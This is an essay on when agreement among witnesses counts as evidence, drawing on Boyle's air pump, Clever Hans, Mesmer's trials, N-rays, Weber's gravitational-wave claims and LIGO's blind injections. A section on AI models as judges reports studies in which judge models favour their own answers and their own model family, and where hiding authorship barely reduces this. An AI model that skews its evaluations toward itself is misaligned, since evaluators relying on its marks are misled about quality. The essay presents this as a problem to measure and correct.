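Boyle answered a later attack by Hobbes in *Animadversions upon Mr. Hobbes' Problemata de Vacuo* (1674). He reprinted nearly all of Hobbes's text so that readers could judge it for themselves, and added five or six new experiments. He remarked that it was "much more easy to undervalue a frequent recourse to Experiments" than to explain nature without them.

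In one of the new experiments, Boyle returned to the marbles that had not separated in 1660. He fixed the lower marble inside the receiver and pumped out most of the air before laying the upper one on top. The marbles did not stick, and he could lift the upper one with little more force than its weight required. In the open air, such marbles took considerable force to pull apart. Hobbes had argued that they resist because the world is full and air cannot rush into the gap all at once. In Boyle's new experiment the resistance almost disappeared, although no air seemed to be rushing in. This was more useful than another witness to the 1660 experiment would have been, because it showed what happened when most of the air was missing.

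### Rehearsed in private

People admitted to the Royal Society's rooms saw rehearsed experiments. Shapin explains that the experimenters distinguished between "trying" an experiment, which meant working on it in private until it gave a satisfactory result, and "showing" it, which meant displaying it to others once it worked. Hooke, the Society's curator of experiments, tried experiments in his own rooms and brought the successful ones to the meetings. When the Society planned a blood transfusion, it told him and some colleagues to do it privately first and "then, in case of success, in public". If an experiment failed in front of the members, they blamed Hooke or his equipment and sent him home to practise.

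Practising with difficult apparatus is not dishonest, but the audience saw only a selected run. They could truthfully sign a statement that the experiment had worked without knowing how many times it had failed or what Hooke had changed before it succeeded.

### The horse that did arithmetic

Even an audience that looks hard for trickery can miss what produces a result. In Berlin in 1904, Wilhelm von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher, exhibited a horse, Hans, that he had taught for four years. Hans answered questions by tapping his right forefoot, and appeared to add, multiply, read, spell from a numbered table of letters, work out dates and recognise musical notes. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) gives the full history, with an introduction by Carl Stumpf, the psychologist who directed the investigation.

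Thousands of people watched, and none could find a signal. In July a sceptical zoologist and explorer, Carl Georg Schillings, tested the horse himself and got correct answers when von Osten was not there, which made fraud by the owner much harder to believe.

On 11 and 12 September a group of 13 examined the case for more than four hours each day. The group included a sensory physiologist, the director of the Berlin zoo, a veterinary scientist, Stumpf, and Paul Busch, a circus manager who knew how people train animals to perform. One member watched von Osten's head, another his eyes, and others his left and right hands. Busch watched his behaviour as a whole, then watched another series with no other spectators, but the group found no signal.

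The group also tried to keep the answer from the questioner. Schillings gave Hans a number while von Osten was indoors, then left, and von Osten came back and asked Hans to do a sum with it. In five such tests, Hans nearly always tapped the original number instead of the answer. The group attributed this partly to a misunderstanding, because Schillings had told Hans in the first two tests to repeat the number. The members who had stayed in the yard presumably also knew the number, so Hans may have had help.

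All 13 signed a statement that they had found no deliberate signals and that they also excluded unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar". They recommended a serious investigation and did not claim that Hans could think, though many newspaper readers believed they had. Stumpf complained about this afterwards, but the statement's wording had encouraged this belief. Once readers heard that deliberate signals and familiar unintentional ones had been excluded, they could think of few explanations other than a clever horse.

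Stumpf's assistant Oskar Pfungst began the decisive experiments in October. He compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did, using the same kinds of questions in both. To keep the answer from everyone present, he showed number cards to the horse so that no person could see them. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Later Pfungst fitted Hans with large blinders and compared trials in which the horse could see the questioner with trials in which it could not.

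| Task | Correct with the questioner's knowledge or in the questioner's sight | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numbers on cards | 98% of 42 trials | 8% of 49 trials |
| Finding a written word | all of 14 trials | none of 12 trials |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 trials | 3 of 31 trials |
| Tapping a requested number while wearing large blinders | 89% of 56 trials | 6% of 35 trials |

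The first three rows show that Hans could not read or add, because his success depended on somebody else's knowledge. The last row shows that he got the help through his eyes. The blinders von Osten first supplied were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had peered round them. If Pfungst had counted those trials as ones in which the horse could not see, as von Osten did, Hans would have seemed to be right about half the time without seeing the questioner. Several earlier observers had made this mistake and announced that blinders made no difference.

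Pfungst then found the signal. After asking a question, people leaned forward very slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, they relaxed and their heads jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. The questioners did not know they were doing this. Pfungst tried to confirm the order of events with two observers and two stopwatches, but von Osten's movements were so small that the results were poor. The jerk clearly came before the horse's reaction in 0% to 88% of trials, depending on which of the six series was measured.

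Pfungst got a much clearer answer when he used the signal on purpose. He asked Hans for 13 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 20, and Hans tapped 20. When he asked for three plus four and did not move until 14, Hans tapped 14. He made 26 such tests with similar results. He also took the horse's part, tapping with his hand while people stood beside him and thought of a number. Of 25 people, 23 made the same kind of movement, usually smaller than a millimetre, and none of them guessed what he was watching for.

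More witnesses would not have solved the problem, and better ones would not have helped much. According to Stumpf, people who were later told exactly which movements to look for went back to watch von Osten and Hans and still insisted that there was nothing to see. Busch, an expert on the signals that trainers use, was right that von Osten was not using any of them. Stumpf himself had expected any accidental signal to be a faint whisper through the nose, because he doubted that a horse could see a movement that a circus manager had missed. While the September group had asked whether anybody was using tricks, Pfungst asked what the correct answers depended on, which he could answer before he knew what the signal was.

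### Blindfolds in 1784

French investigators had used the same approach 120 years earlier. Franz Anton Mesmer, a German physician working in Paris, claimed to cure people by directing an invisible fluid he called *animal magnetism*. Many of his patients went into convulsions, which he took as a sign the treatment was working. In 1784 Louis XVI appointed two commissions to examine the claim. The better-known one had four physicians from the Paris Faculty of Medicine and five members of the Academy of Sciences, among them Benjamin Franklin and the chemist Antoine Lavoisier. It published its findings in the *Report of Dr. Benjamin Franklin, and other commissioners*.

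The commissioners began by attending the group treatments. They did not doubt that the convulsions they saw were real, but concluded that too much was happening at once to find the cause there. So they arranged *blind* trials, in which the patient did not know whether anybody was applying the treatment. Mesmer would not cooperate, and his follower Charles Deslon acted as the magnetiser.

Deslon magnetised one apricot tree in Franklin's garden at Passy. He had chosen a boy of about 12 who he said was sensitive to the fluid. The commissioners blindfolded the boy and led him to four untreated trees. He sweated and coughed at the first, felt worse at the next two, and fainted at the fourth, about 24 feet from the magnetised tree. Deslon suggested that all trees carry some magnetism naturally. The commissioners answered that, if so, a sensitive person could not walk through a garden without risking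 convulsions.

That trial showed that a patient could have the reaction without the treatment. Another trial tested the treatment without the patient's knowledge. A woman who had reacted strongly before sat talking near a doorway covered with paper while a magnetiser worked on her from the other side for half an hour, and she noticed nothing. When he came into the room and magnetised her openly, she went into convulsions within about three minutes.

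Franklin and the other commissioners concluded that imagination alone could produce convulsions and that magnetism had no effect without it. They could reach this conclusion without explaining how an expectation makes somebody faint. They did not prove that the magnetic fluid doesn't exist, and a believer could still suppose that it was present but did nothing noticeable, much as Hobbes had supposed that a fluid passed through Boyle's seals. But a fluid that has no effect unless the patient expects one could not justify the treatment.

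### What a demonstration leaves open

A *demonstration* shows that something happened, while a *controlled trial* shows what the result depends on, by changing one condition, keeping the others as similar as possible, and comparing the outcomes. Hans's public appearances and Deslon's treatment sessions were demonstrations. The witnesses were right that the horse tapped the correct number and that the patients convulsed.

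Controlled trials matter for procedural consensus because they extend what people can agree on without a theory. Von Osten and Pfungst had incompatible explanations of Hans's answers, but both could count how often the horse was right when the questioner did not know the answer. Such a comparison can still miss a cause that nobody thought to vary, and it can be badly arranged, as it was when the horse's blinders were too small. Boyle wanted detailed reports to help readers picture what happened. A detailed report of a controlled trial also lets them check which conditions the experimenters changed and which they only believed they had kept the same.

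A Google demonstration from December 2023 illustrates the problem. The video *Hands-on with Gemini* showed a person drawing pictures, moving objects and making hand gestures while the voice of Google's new AI model, Gemini, commented as if watching live. In one scene, a hand silently made three gestures, and the voice said the person was playing rock, paper, scissors. Google explained in a note with the video that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers.

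Google also explained in an article for developers, *How it's Made*, that its staff had shown the model still pictures and typed their questions. For the hand game, they had supplied pictures of all three gestures together, asked what the person was doing, and added "Hint: it's a game." Parmy Olson of Bloomberg reported that the exchange had not happened in real time or by voice, and other journalists called the video misleading. Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, replied that the prompts and answers were real but shortened, and that the video illustrated what people might build with the model.

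The people who watched the video were virtual witnesses. It gave them a far more vivid picture than any engraving of Boyle's could, but the wrong idea of the procedure. The written article was duller but much better evidence, and critics could correct the impression only because Google had published it. Later AI systems can talk with a user about live video, but this demonstration established only that the model named the game when given three still pictures, a question and a hint.

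The article gives no result for the same pictures without the hint, so it does not show how much the hint contributed. Google could have tested many sets of pictures with and without the hint, included gestures that belong to no game, and counted the correct answers in each condition. It could also have taken Pfungst's precaution and had someone who had not seen the pictures write the questions, so that the questioner could not give away the answer.

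## When agreement among witnesses is evidence

Boyle thought that two agreeing witnesses could make a matter of fact morally certain. The strength of their agreement as evidence depends on how likely they would have been to agree if the result had not occurred, which Boyle never calculated.

### What each witness adds

Suppose a surprising result has a 10% probability of being real before anyone reports it. Each witness would report it 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not, so a report is four times as likely if the result is real. Bayes's rule, the standard method for revising a probability in light of evidence, multiplies the odds that the result is real by four for each independent report. The odds start at 1 to 9, so three reports bring them to 64 to 9, a probability of about 88%.

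"Independent" here means only that the witnesses' mistakes are unrelated. If the result is not real, one witness's false report must not make another's more likely. Witnesses who see the same real event will naturally agree, and they can still be independent in this sense.

If the second and third witnesses only repeat what the first told them, they would say the same thing whether or not the result was real. Their reports therefore leave the odds at 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%, although a reader sees the same three signatures as when the witnesses are independent.

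The philosopher Alvin Goldman turned this into a general test. A person's agreement counts only to the extent that they are more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false, so a guru's followers add nothing to the guru's word. Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), objects that Goldman's emphasis on independence undervalues groups whose members rely on one another, because such members can divide the work and criticise each other's conclusions. The arithmetic can accommodate this. Suppose a colleague who reads the first witness's report critically would endorse it 90% of the time if it were true and 45% if it were false. The colleague's endorsement doubles the odds to 8 to 9, which raises the probability that the report is true from 31% to 47%.

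Witnesses who never speak to each other can still share a fault. Suppose there is a 5% chance that something nobody has noticed, like von Osten's head movements, would make all three report the result whether or not it was real. Their agreement then multiplies the odds by about nine instead of 64, and the probability that the result is real falls from 88% to about 51%. Adding witnesses could not raise it above 69%, even with the hundred that Sprat had in mind and even if they never missed a real result. There would still be a 5% chance that the fault alone produced a unanimous report, so that report would be at most 20 times more likely if the result were real than if it were not. A trial that ruled out the fault would remove this limit.

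Judges who each give many verdicts let statisticians measure the problem directly. They use the correlation between two judges' errors, written ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. If *n* judges have errors of the same variance σ², and every pair correlates at ρ, their average error has variance σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. Independent judges would have σ²/*n*. The panel is therefore as precise as a smaller number of independent judges, its *effective number*:

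*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Ten judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred such judges still provide slightly less than two would. This calculation covers only errors that vary from case to case. If all ten judges mark every answer two points too high, averaging their scores leaves that bias in place, and it can't be detected from the correlation.

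### N-rays

In the spring of 1903 René Blondlot, a respected physicist at the University of Nancy, announced a new kind of radiation and named it after the city. N-rays supposedly made a small electric spark, or a screen coated with phosphorescent paint, slightly brighter. Other scientists, most of them French, soon confirmed the effect. According to the American Physical Society's *September 1904*, they also reported that metals, rabbits, frogs and the human brain gave off the rays, but wood did not. The Spectator's *Science and Accuracy* (1907) put the number of original papers at 176 in about three years. By number of witnesses, N-rays were far better established than the fall of the mercury in Boyle's receiver.

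Many physicists, especially in Britain and Germany, saw no N-rays. Believers replied that these observers' eyes were not sensitive enough, and some suggested that only the Latin races could see the effect. This reply took away most of the confirmations' value as evidence, because if everyone who fails to see N-rays has bad eyes by definition, the remaining witnesses will all report N-rays whether or not they exist.

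The American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory in 1904 and described what he found in a letter to *Nature*. Hines's *What Ever Happened to n-Rays?* reprints the letter in full. Wood could see none of the changes his hosts described, so he began altering the apparatus without their knowledge.

Wood asked the observers to call out the moments when he put his hand between the source and the spark. They never got it right, and they reported changes in brightness while his hand was still. In another experiment, an aluminium prism supposedly spread the rays into bands, which the observer located to within a tenth of a millimetre by moving a phosphorescent line across them. Wood removed the prism in the dark, and the observer went on finding the bands in the same places. He then asked which way round the prism was standing. The experimenter and his assistant were wrong in all three trials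 and blamed fatigue. Someone guessing would have a one in eight chance of being wrong all three times, so those trials alone prove little, but people who could see the bands should have had no difficulty. In a third experiment, a steel file held near the eyes supposedly made a dim clock face easier to read. The observer reported the same improvement after Wood secretly replaced the file with a wooden copy.

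Blondlot's laboratory also had photographs, which seemed not to depend on human eyesight. Wood noticed that the spark's brightness varied by about a quarter from moment to moment, and that an experimenter built up each image from five-second exposures, shifting the plate by hand. The experimenter knew which image was supposed to be brighter and could have unintentionally exposed it for a fraction of a second longer each time. Wood proposed repeating the photographs with two sealed screens, one of which would block the rays, without telling the experimenter which was in place. The French journal *Revue scientifique* suggested asking Blondlot to distinguish sealed boxes of tempered steel from identical boxes of lead. He refused, saying the phenomena were "far too delicate for such a trial".

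Within months of Wood's letter, hardly anyone believed in N-rays, though Blondlot continued to work on them for years. Wood was only one witness, reporting what he had done in a dark room. His testimony could outweigh so many papers because observers who were seeing N-rays, rather than what they expected to see, would almost certainly have noticed that the prism was gone. Nobody had to take his word for it, since any believer could have run their own test with sealed boxes.

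### When consensus signals knowledge

Miller argues that a consensus probably rests on knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation of it. The rival explanations are luck, a bias or misleading evidence that affects everyone, and a decision to present a united front. He takes an example of the last from the historian John Beatty. In 1956 leading geneticists signed a US National Academy of Sciences report on radiation that hid serious disagreements about safe doses. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and they doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty. Miller sets three conditions that together make such explanations unlikely:

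- *Social calibration*: the parties use the same standards of evidence, the same formal methods and the same basic description of the subject.
- *Apparent consilience of evidence*: varied lines of evidence all seem to agree.
- *Social diversity*: the people who agree come from different social backgrounds.

Miller's account is useful for procedural consensus because social calibration does not require a shared explanation. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about reality, but they use the same mathematics and accept the same predictions. Miller holds that they can have a knowledge-based consensus on whatever all the interpretations share. Steve Fuller, another philosopher, worries that such agreement hides deep differences that may surface later. Miller replies that members of a group can have different reasons for accepting a claim as a basis for joint work. The agreement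 must still be about something definite. On one reading of the event, the text from a 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo would fail this requirement because delegates could each interpret phrases such as "women's empowerment" in their own way. Two laboratories would also fail it if they agreed that a model had "solved" a task but meant different things by the word.

The N-ray observers shared a standard, since they all judged brightness by eye. Their evidence also looked varied, with sparks, screens, clock faces and photographs, but all of it depended on observers who knew what ought to happen. Evidence can easily seem consilient when all of it shares a fault. The observers' lack of diversity was a clearer warning, because so many of the confirmations came from one country, where scientists had reason to want a discovery to match the German Wilhelm Röntgen's X-rays.

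A mixed group would have been more reliable, but it could still have been wrong. Miller discusses the philosopher Miriam Solomon's argument that people with quite different biases can drift towards the same conclusion. In Nancy, loyalty to a colleague, ambition and patriotism could all have led people to favour N-rays.

In *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), Helen Longino looks instead at how a community handles criticism, and sets out four norms. The community must have public venues for criticism, its members must change their views in response to it, critics and defenders must be able to appeal to shared public standards, and intellectual authority must be roughly equal, so that power or rank does not decide whose objections count. They matter because silence is evidence only where people with objections would have voiced them and been heard. The believers in N-rays broke two of the norms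 when they dismissed foreign critics' eyesight and refused the sealed boxes. Physics as a whole did much better, since journals printed Wood's letter in English, French and German within a few weeks, and most readers changed their minds. Whether the norms were met therefore depends on which community one assesses, and an outsider who heard only from the believers could have been badly misled.

Solomon has also criticised attempts to produce consensus by discussion. The US National Institutes of Health used to hold conferences at which a panel of doctors and scientists with no stake in a disputed treatment heard the evidence and issued a joint statement. According to Wilde's book review, *Miriam Solomon's Making Medical Knowledge*, Solomon argues from the history of these conferences that they did not help to resolve the controversies. Her main complaint is that the specialists had usually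 reached agreement before a panel met. Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel defend the conferences. *Questions médicales controversées, déclarations de consensus et participation du public* takes a middle position and proposes reviewing past conferences to find out whether their public sessions changed the recommendations.

The N-ray case supports Solomon on the main point. A neutral panel that met in early 1904 to discuss the published papers would have seen dozens of confirmations, along with failures that the believers had already explained away. It could have helped by insisting on a blind trial, which Wood thought would take a day.

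### "Hobbes was right"

Shapin and Schaffer end *Leviathan and the Air-Pump* with the much more radical view that "it is ourselves and not reality that is responsible for what we know", and add that Hobbes was right. People made the rules about who could be a witness, what a proper report contained and which disputes were out of order. On a relativist reading, the facts are products of those rules, Boyle's facts prevailed because his community did, and a community with other rules would have had different but equally good facts.

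This reading has roots in the Strong Programme, a movement in the sociology of science that David Bloor helped found. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* describes his "symmetry thesis", which calls for social explanations of scientists' beliefs whether the beliefs are true or false. This has some merit as advice to historians. Someone who explained N-rays by patriotism and X-rays by the facts would overlook any ambition and rivalry in the study of X-rays. But French physicists went against national pride when they accepted X-rays, discovered in Germany, and gave up N-rays, reported in France.

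A procedure can also be conventional and still track the truth. People chose the length of the inch, but their choice does not determine whether mercury stands 29 or 12 of those inches high. Goldman's test for a good convention is whether the reports would have been different if the world had been different. Both Boyle's laboratory and the one at Nancy followed rules that people had invented. Boyle's reports passed the test, because the mercury rose when he let air back into the receiver, but the reports from Nancy failed it, because they stayed the same when Wood took away the prism.

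Preferring procedures that pass this test may be one more convention, as a relativist can answer, but a community without that convention suffers consequences that don't depend on anyone's philosophy. One of Blondlot's colleagues hoped to use N-rays to see the outlines of internal organs, and no agreement among doctors would have made that work. Shapin and Schaffer's weaker claim, that people decide which procedures to trust and can choose badly, is easier to defend.

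### AI models as judges

Evaluators who have AI models score other models' replies sometimes use a panel of judges, hoping that their mistakes will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers. Each model decided, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people.

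The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. A panel of any size with that correlation would be worth at most 2.6. The nine were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% when unanimous. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of all the pairs, and its best member was right on 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.

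Choosing judges from different companies did not help. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two judges came from different developers. The closest pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel of the best judge from each company was worth only 1.9. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Ambiguity in the sentence pairs explains little of the result. When nine models reject the majority's reading of an ambiguous pair, their own reading may be defensible, but the answer key would still count it as nine matching errors. Yet on pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. On a separate test that asked which of two replies was better, with fixed right answers, it was equivalent to 2.0. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones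 may differ more from each other, though nothing in the result suggests that more accurate models are more independent. Kohli also cites a 2025 survey of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, which found that on some benchmarks, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time.

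Judges can also favour their own work. This bias is hard to measure because a model that gives its own answers the highest marks may have written the best ones. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the marks a model gives its own answers with separate "gold" judgments of their quality. *Play Favorites* (2025) also controlled for quality and found that OpenAI's GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured their own answers. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from the same family, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. Judges can also underrate their own work. On one dataset in *UDA* (2025), judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% lower to 90% higher than other judges' ratings.

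Concealing who wrote an answer works much less well than Pfungst's precautions did. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a November study of answers to medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, and hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias. *UDA* reports that larger models favour themselves less when the names are shown. This is probably because the text itself still carries the features a judge prefers, so hiding the names does not block the judge's cues as blinders blocked the horse's.

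Evaluators can stop models from marking their own answers, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) does, but judges may still favour other models from their own family. The same study cites evidence that judges also favour unrelated models that behave like them. If the judges and the model under test share a misconception, the judges will pass the resulting mistakes, and their agreement will look like confirmation that the answers are correct.

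The second premise therefore holds only if readers know something about how the witnesses' errors are related. For AI judges, evaluators can find this out by including answers whose quality they already know, some of them wrong but plausible, and using the judges' mistakes on those answers to calculate the effective number. Kohli recommends doing this for every panel, and treating a panel's results with caution if the effective number is less than half the number of judges. The method requires some answers that people have marked or that have a reliable key. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that when a judge is no more capable than the model it is judging, no statistical correction can reduce the number of such answers needed by more than half.

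## Replication, the experimenter's regress and calibration

Checking AI judges against answers of known quality is a form of *calibration*, which means testing an instrument or method on a case whose answer is known. Calibration matters most when two parties follow the same procedure and get different results, because they have to work out whose apparatus is at fault. The third premise of the argument requires that other people can repeat a procedure and tell whether they did so properly, and the owners of air pumps in the 1660s had trouble with both.

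### Pumps that few people could work

Shapin traced about seven pumps, some of them doubtful. Boyle gave his first to the Royal Society and had one or two redesigned versions built, which ran mainly in Oxford. Christiaan Huygens had one in The Hague from 1661, and the Montmor Academy had one in Paris. There was probably another at Christ's College, Cambridge, and there may have been one in Halifax. Huygens was the only philosopher of the decade to build a pump that Boyle and Hooke did not directly manage. Owners kept rebuilding their pumps, so two results from the same laboratory might come from effectively different machines.

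When Boyle prepared a sequel to *New Experiments* seven years after the original experiments, he had heard of only "one or two engines that were brought to be fit to work". The owners of these air pumps had added one or two new experiments. The situation had hardly improved by the mid-1670s, so if two owners contradicted each other, almost nobody else had a pump to check their results.

### Water that stayed up

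Boyle had also tried Torricelli's experiment in the receiver with a four-foot tube of water instead of mercury. As he pumped out the air, the water sank until it stood only about a foot high, which fitted his mercury result.

Huygens at first saw the water fall too, along with bubbles coming out of it, which he took to be dissolved air. He left the water in the emptied receiver overnight, until it gave off no more bubbles, and repeated the trial. This time the water stayed at the top of the tube however long he pumped. Historians call this *anomalous suspension*.

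Huygens thought he had removed the air, so he supposed that some finer fluid was holding the purged water up. He also thought the water stayed up only in good pumps, which made the effect a test of a pump's quality. In London the same result counted against his pump. In an English letter printed in *Oeuvres complètes. Tome IV. Correspondance 1662-1663*, a volume of Huygens's correspondence, the writer objects that Huygens had merely supposed the receiver to be "quite void of air" because he could not pump any more out. Each side could judge the other's pump by its own expectation, since someone who expected purged water to fall in a vacuum would blame the pump if the water stayed up, and someone who expected it to stay up would blame the pump if the water fell.

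Hooke and other members of the Royal Society tried to produce the effect and failed, and for more than 18 months the English did not accept it as a matter of fact. By the spring of 1663 it was clear that they would accept it only if it appeared in one of their own pumps. Huygens travelled to London and helped them produce it. The Royal Society's *An experiment of Christian Huygens 'touching the Suspension of Water'* is dated 8 July 1663. Huygens reported that the experiment also succeeded two or three times in a seven-foot tube, with Boyle among the witnesses.

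The visit showed that the water stayed up, but not why. Boyle granted that the London trials had gone well, but pointed out that nobody had used a gauge to measure how much air remained. He thought enough might be left to hold up three or four feet of water. Huygens's later account in a French journal, reprinted in his *Oeuvres complètes. Tome VII. Correspondance 1670-1675*, also separates the two questions, giving his observations first and then his conjectures about their cause.

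The cause is still in dispute. Nauenberg, in *Solution to the Long Standing Puzzle of Huygens' "Anomalous Suspension"*, sides with Boyle after repeating both trials with a modern pump. Ordinary water releases its dissolved air as the pressure drops, and this air collects at the top of the tube and pushes the column down. Purged water releases almost no air, so the column stays up until the pressure in the receiver is too low to support it. For a four-foot column that happens at about 15% of atmospheric pressure, which Nauenberg thinks the early pumps did not reach. When he put two tubes under one receiver, the tap water fell while the previously boiled water stayed up.

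*Early observations of negative pressures in liquids* offers a different explanation, that purged liquid clings to itself and to the glass, and so can hang under tension. This better fits another report from the time, in which Boyle and Lord Brouncker, the Royal Society's president, found that well-purged mercury could stand 52 inches high in a tube without any air pump. The whole atmosphere supports only about 30 inches, so leftover air cannot account for the rest. Both explanations may be partly right, and both are consistent with the finding that purging the water changes the outcome, which has held up through more than three centuries of disagreement about its cause.

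Huygens's letter was not enough to pass the experiment on. Purging water of air is fiddly, and a little remaining air can bring the column down, so an experimenter could follow the letter and still fail. The experiment was replicated only when someone who had already done it worked on somebody else's pump.

### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins based a general argument on cases like this. In one of his examples, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, an experienced builder with excellent contacts struggled to get two powerful gas lasers working. But he could always tell whether he had succeeded, because a working laser could vaporise concrete. Huygens and Boyle had no comparable sign that their equipment worked, and neither did the physicists who looked for gravitational waves in the 1970s.

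Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space predicted by Einstein's general theory of relativity. Joseph Weber, of the University of Maryland, tried to detect them with a large aluminium bar hung in a vacuum. A wave should make the bar vibrate very slightly, and crystals attached to the bar turned vibrations into an electrical signal. Traffic, heat and electrical noise can also produce a signal, so Weber compared recordings from two bars far apart and looked for peaks that occurred in both at once. To estimate how many peaks would coincide by chance, he compared the recordings again with one shifted in time, which should remove real coincidences and leave only accidental ones.

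In 1969 Weber announced that he was detecting gravitational waves about seven times a day. Theorists objected that sources producing so much radiation would soon burn themselves out. Six other groups looked for the waves and found none. Weber criticised all six experiments, and other critics of Weber found fault with five of them.

Collins's *experimenter's regress* says that such a dispute cannot be settled by experiment alone. Applied to Weber, it runs as follows:

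1. To learn whether detectable gravitational waves reach the Earth, physicists need a good detector.
2. A good detector is one that gives the correct result. Running it takes skill, which nobody can write down completely, so a list of parts and instructions cannot guarantee that it works.
3. The correct result is a detection if such waves are arriving and silence if they are not.
4. Whether they are arriving is what the physicists are trying to learn.

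Experimenters cannot tell whether a detector is good until they know the correct result, but they need a good detector to find that result. A group that detects nothing may therefore have shown that there is nothing to find, or may have built a bad detector.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, because the regress ends if something other than the disputed result can show that a detector works. Collins argued that nothing else was available in Weber's case. In interviews between 1972 and 1975, physicists cited the honesty of a group's members, the prestige of their university and even their nationality as reasons for trusting or doubting the group. Feiten points out in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, a set of slides on Collins's chapter, that this evidence doesn't establish Collins's claim, since scientists who use reputation as a shortcut may still have better criteria available.

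### Known signals and impossible ones

Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher of science, thinks Weber's critics did have better criteria. He sets them out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which he wrote with Slobodan Perovic. The critics exchanged data and analysis programs and confirmed one another's results. They calibrated their bars with pulses of known energy, which they could detect. Neither Weber nor the critics could detect such pulses using Weber's method of analysis.

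Weber replied that real waves might come in longer pulses than people expected, and that his method was better at finding them. The critics then ran his method on their own data and searched specifically for long pulses, and still found nothing.

Collins answers that calibration works only if the substitute signal affects the detector in nearly the same way as the unknown one. Usually this assumption is too obvious to mention. But Weber's critics applied an electrical force to one end of the bar, whereas a gravitational wave would act on all of it. One physicist raised this objection at the time and tried to calibrate a detector with the gravity of a small rotating bar. Collins thinks Weber could have resisted his critics for longer by rejecting the electrical pulses as a calibration signal. He could even have rejected the rotating bar, Collins thinks, because the pull of a nearby object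 is not a wave from space.

This is a fair point about logic, but each such move requires further assumptions. To reject the calibration pulses, Weber would have had to posit some property of gravitational waves that let an insensitive detector pick them up while more sensitive ones missed them. He would also have had to explain why the search for long pulses did not find them. Franklin adds that the case is unusual, since in most experiments there is no good reason to doubt that the calibration signal is adequate. Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, accepts that calibration and measurement at the collider depend on each other, but denies that the regress follows.

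The evidence that I would expect to trouble a defender of Weber most did not involve a substitute signal at all.

An error in one of Weber's programs had created false coincidences between his two bars. Weber had also reported coincidences between detectors whose data turned out to have been recorded four hours apart. A gravitational wave travels at the speed of light and crosses the Earth in a small fraction of a second, so it could not have caused those. Collins's objection that an electrical pulse may not resemble a gravitational wave does not apply to this evidence, because a method that detects waves where there can be none is unreliable whatever waves are like. Wood had used the same kind of check when he removed the prism at Nancy.

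Collins and Franklin also disagree about how the dispute ended. Collins (1981), in *Son of Seven Sexes*, holds that most of the negative results were ambivalent, because a group that found nothing might have lacked skill. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had built his own detector, then stated in print and without hedging that Weber was wrong, and others followed. Franklin thinks the negative results would have accumulated and decided the matter even without Garwin's statement. In their joint chapter, *Two Kinds of Case Study and a New Agreement* (2016), Franklin and Collins note that a 1974 conference discussion of gravitational waves fills 56 printed pages, of which the account of Garwin's experiment takes up about a quarter of a page. This counts a little against Collins, though a paper can be influential without lengthy public discussion.

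By then the two were much closer in their views. They agreed that accepting a result always has a social component, and Collins denies ever saying that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication is impossible. *Conflicting Expert Testimony and the Search for Gravitational Waves* (2022) also looks for common ground. It accepts that the experiments alone may not have forced an end to the dispute, but argues that physicists had good reasons to trust one side more. That seems right, because although no single test compelled anyone to abandon Weber's position, defending it required a new excuse for each test, while defending the critics' position required very few.

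### A secret signal

Weber's successors calibrated their analysts as well as their instruments. LIGO, a pair of detectors in the United States, and Virgo, in Italy, use lasers to measure tiny changes in the distance between mirrors several kilometres apart. Before the detectors' 2009–2010 run, the analysts agreed to a *blind injection* test, in which a few colleagues could secretly move the mirrors to imitate a gravitational wave. Those colleagues would put the details in an envelope, which might record several false signals or none.

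On 16 September 2010 the detectors picked up a strong signal of the kind expected from two dense stars or black holes spiralling together. According to LIGO, the analysts knew that it might be a test, but they alerted astronomers, who pointed telescopes at the part of the sky it seemed to come from. The analysts calculated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years. They wrote a paper announcing the discovery, a separate committee checked the work, and the members voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to publish. On 14 March 2011, with 300 people in the room, they opened the envelope and learned that the signal had been a test.

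The analysts had found the signal but had apparently misread it. They had inferred two black holes in the direction of the constellation Canis Major, while the envelope described a black hole and a neutron star somewhere else. Within hours they traced the discrepancy to the injection. The injection team had used old software with an outdated model of the wave and a wrong sign at one detector. After correcting for these errors, the analysts recovered the right values. A calibration signal can therefore contain mistakes, because it is also produced by a procedure that people can get wrong.

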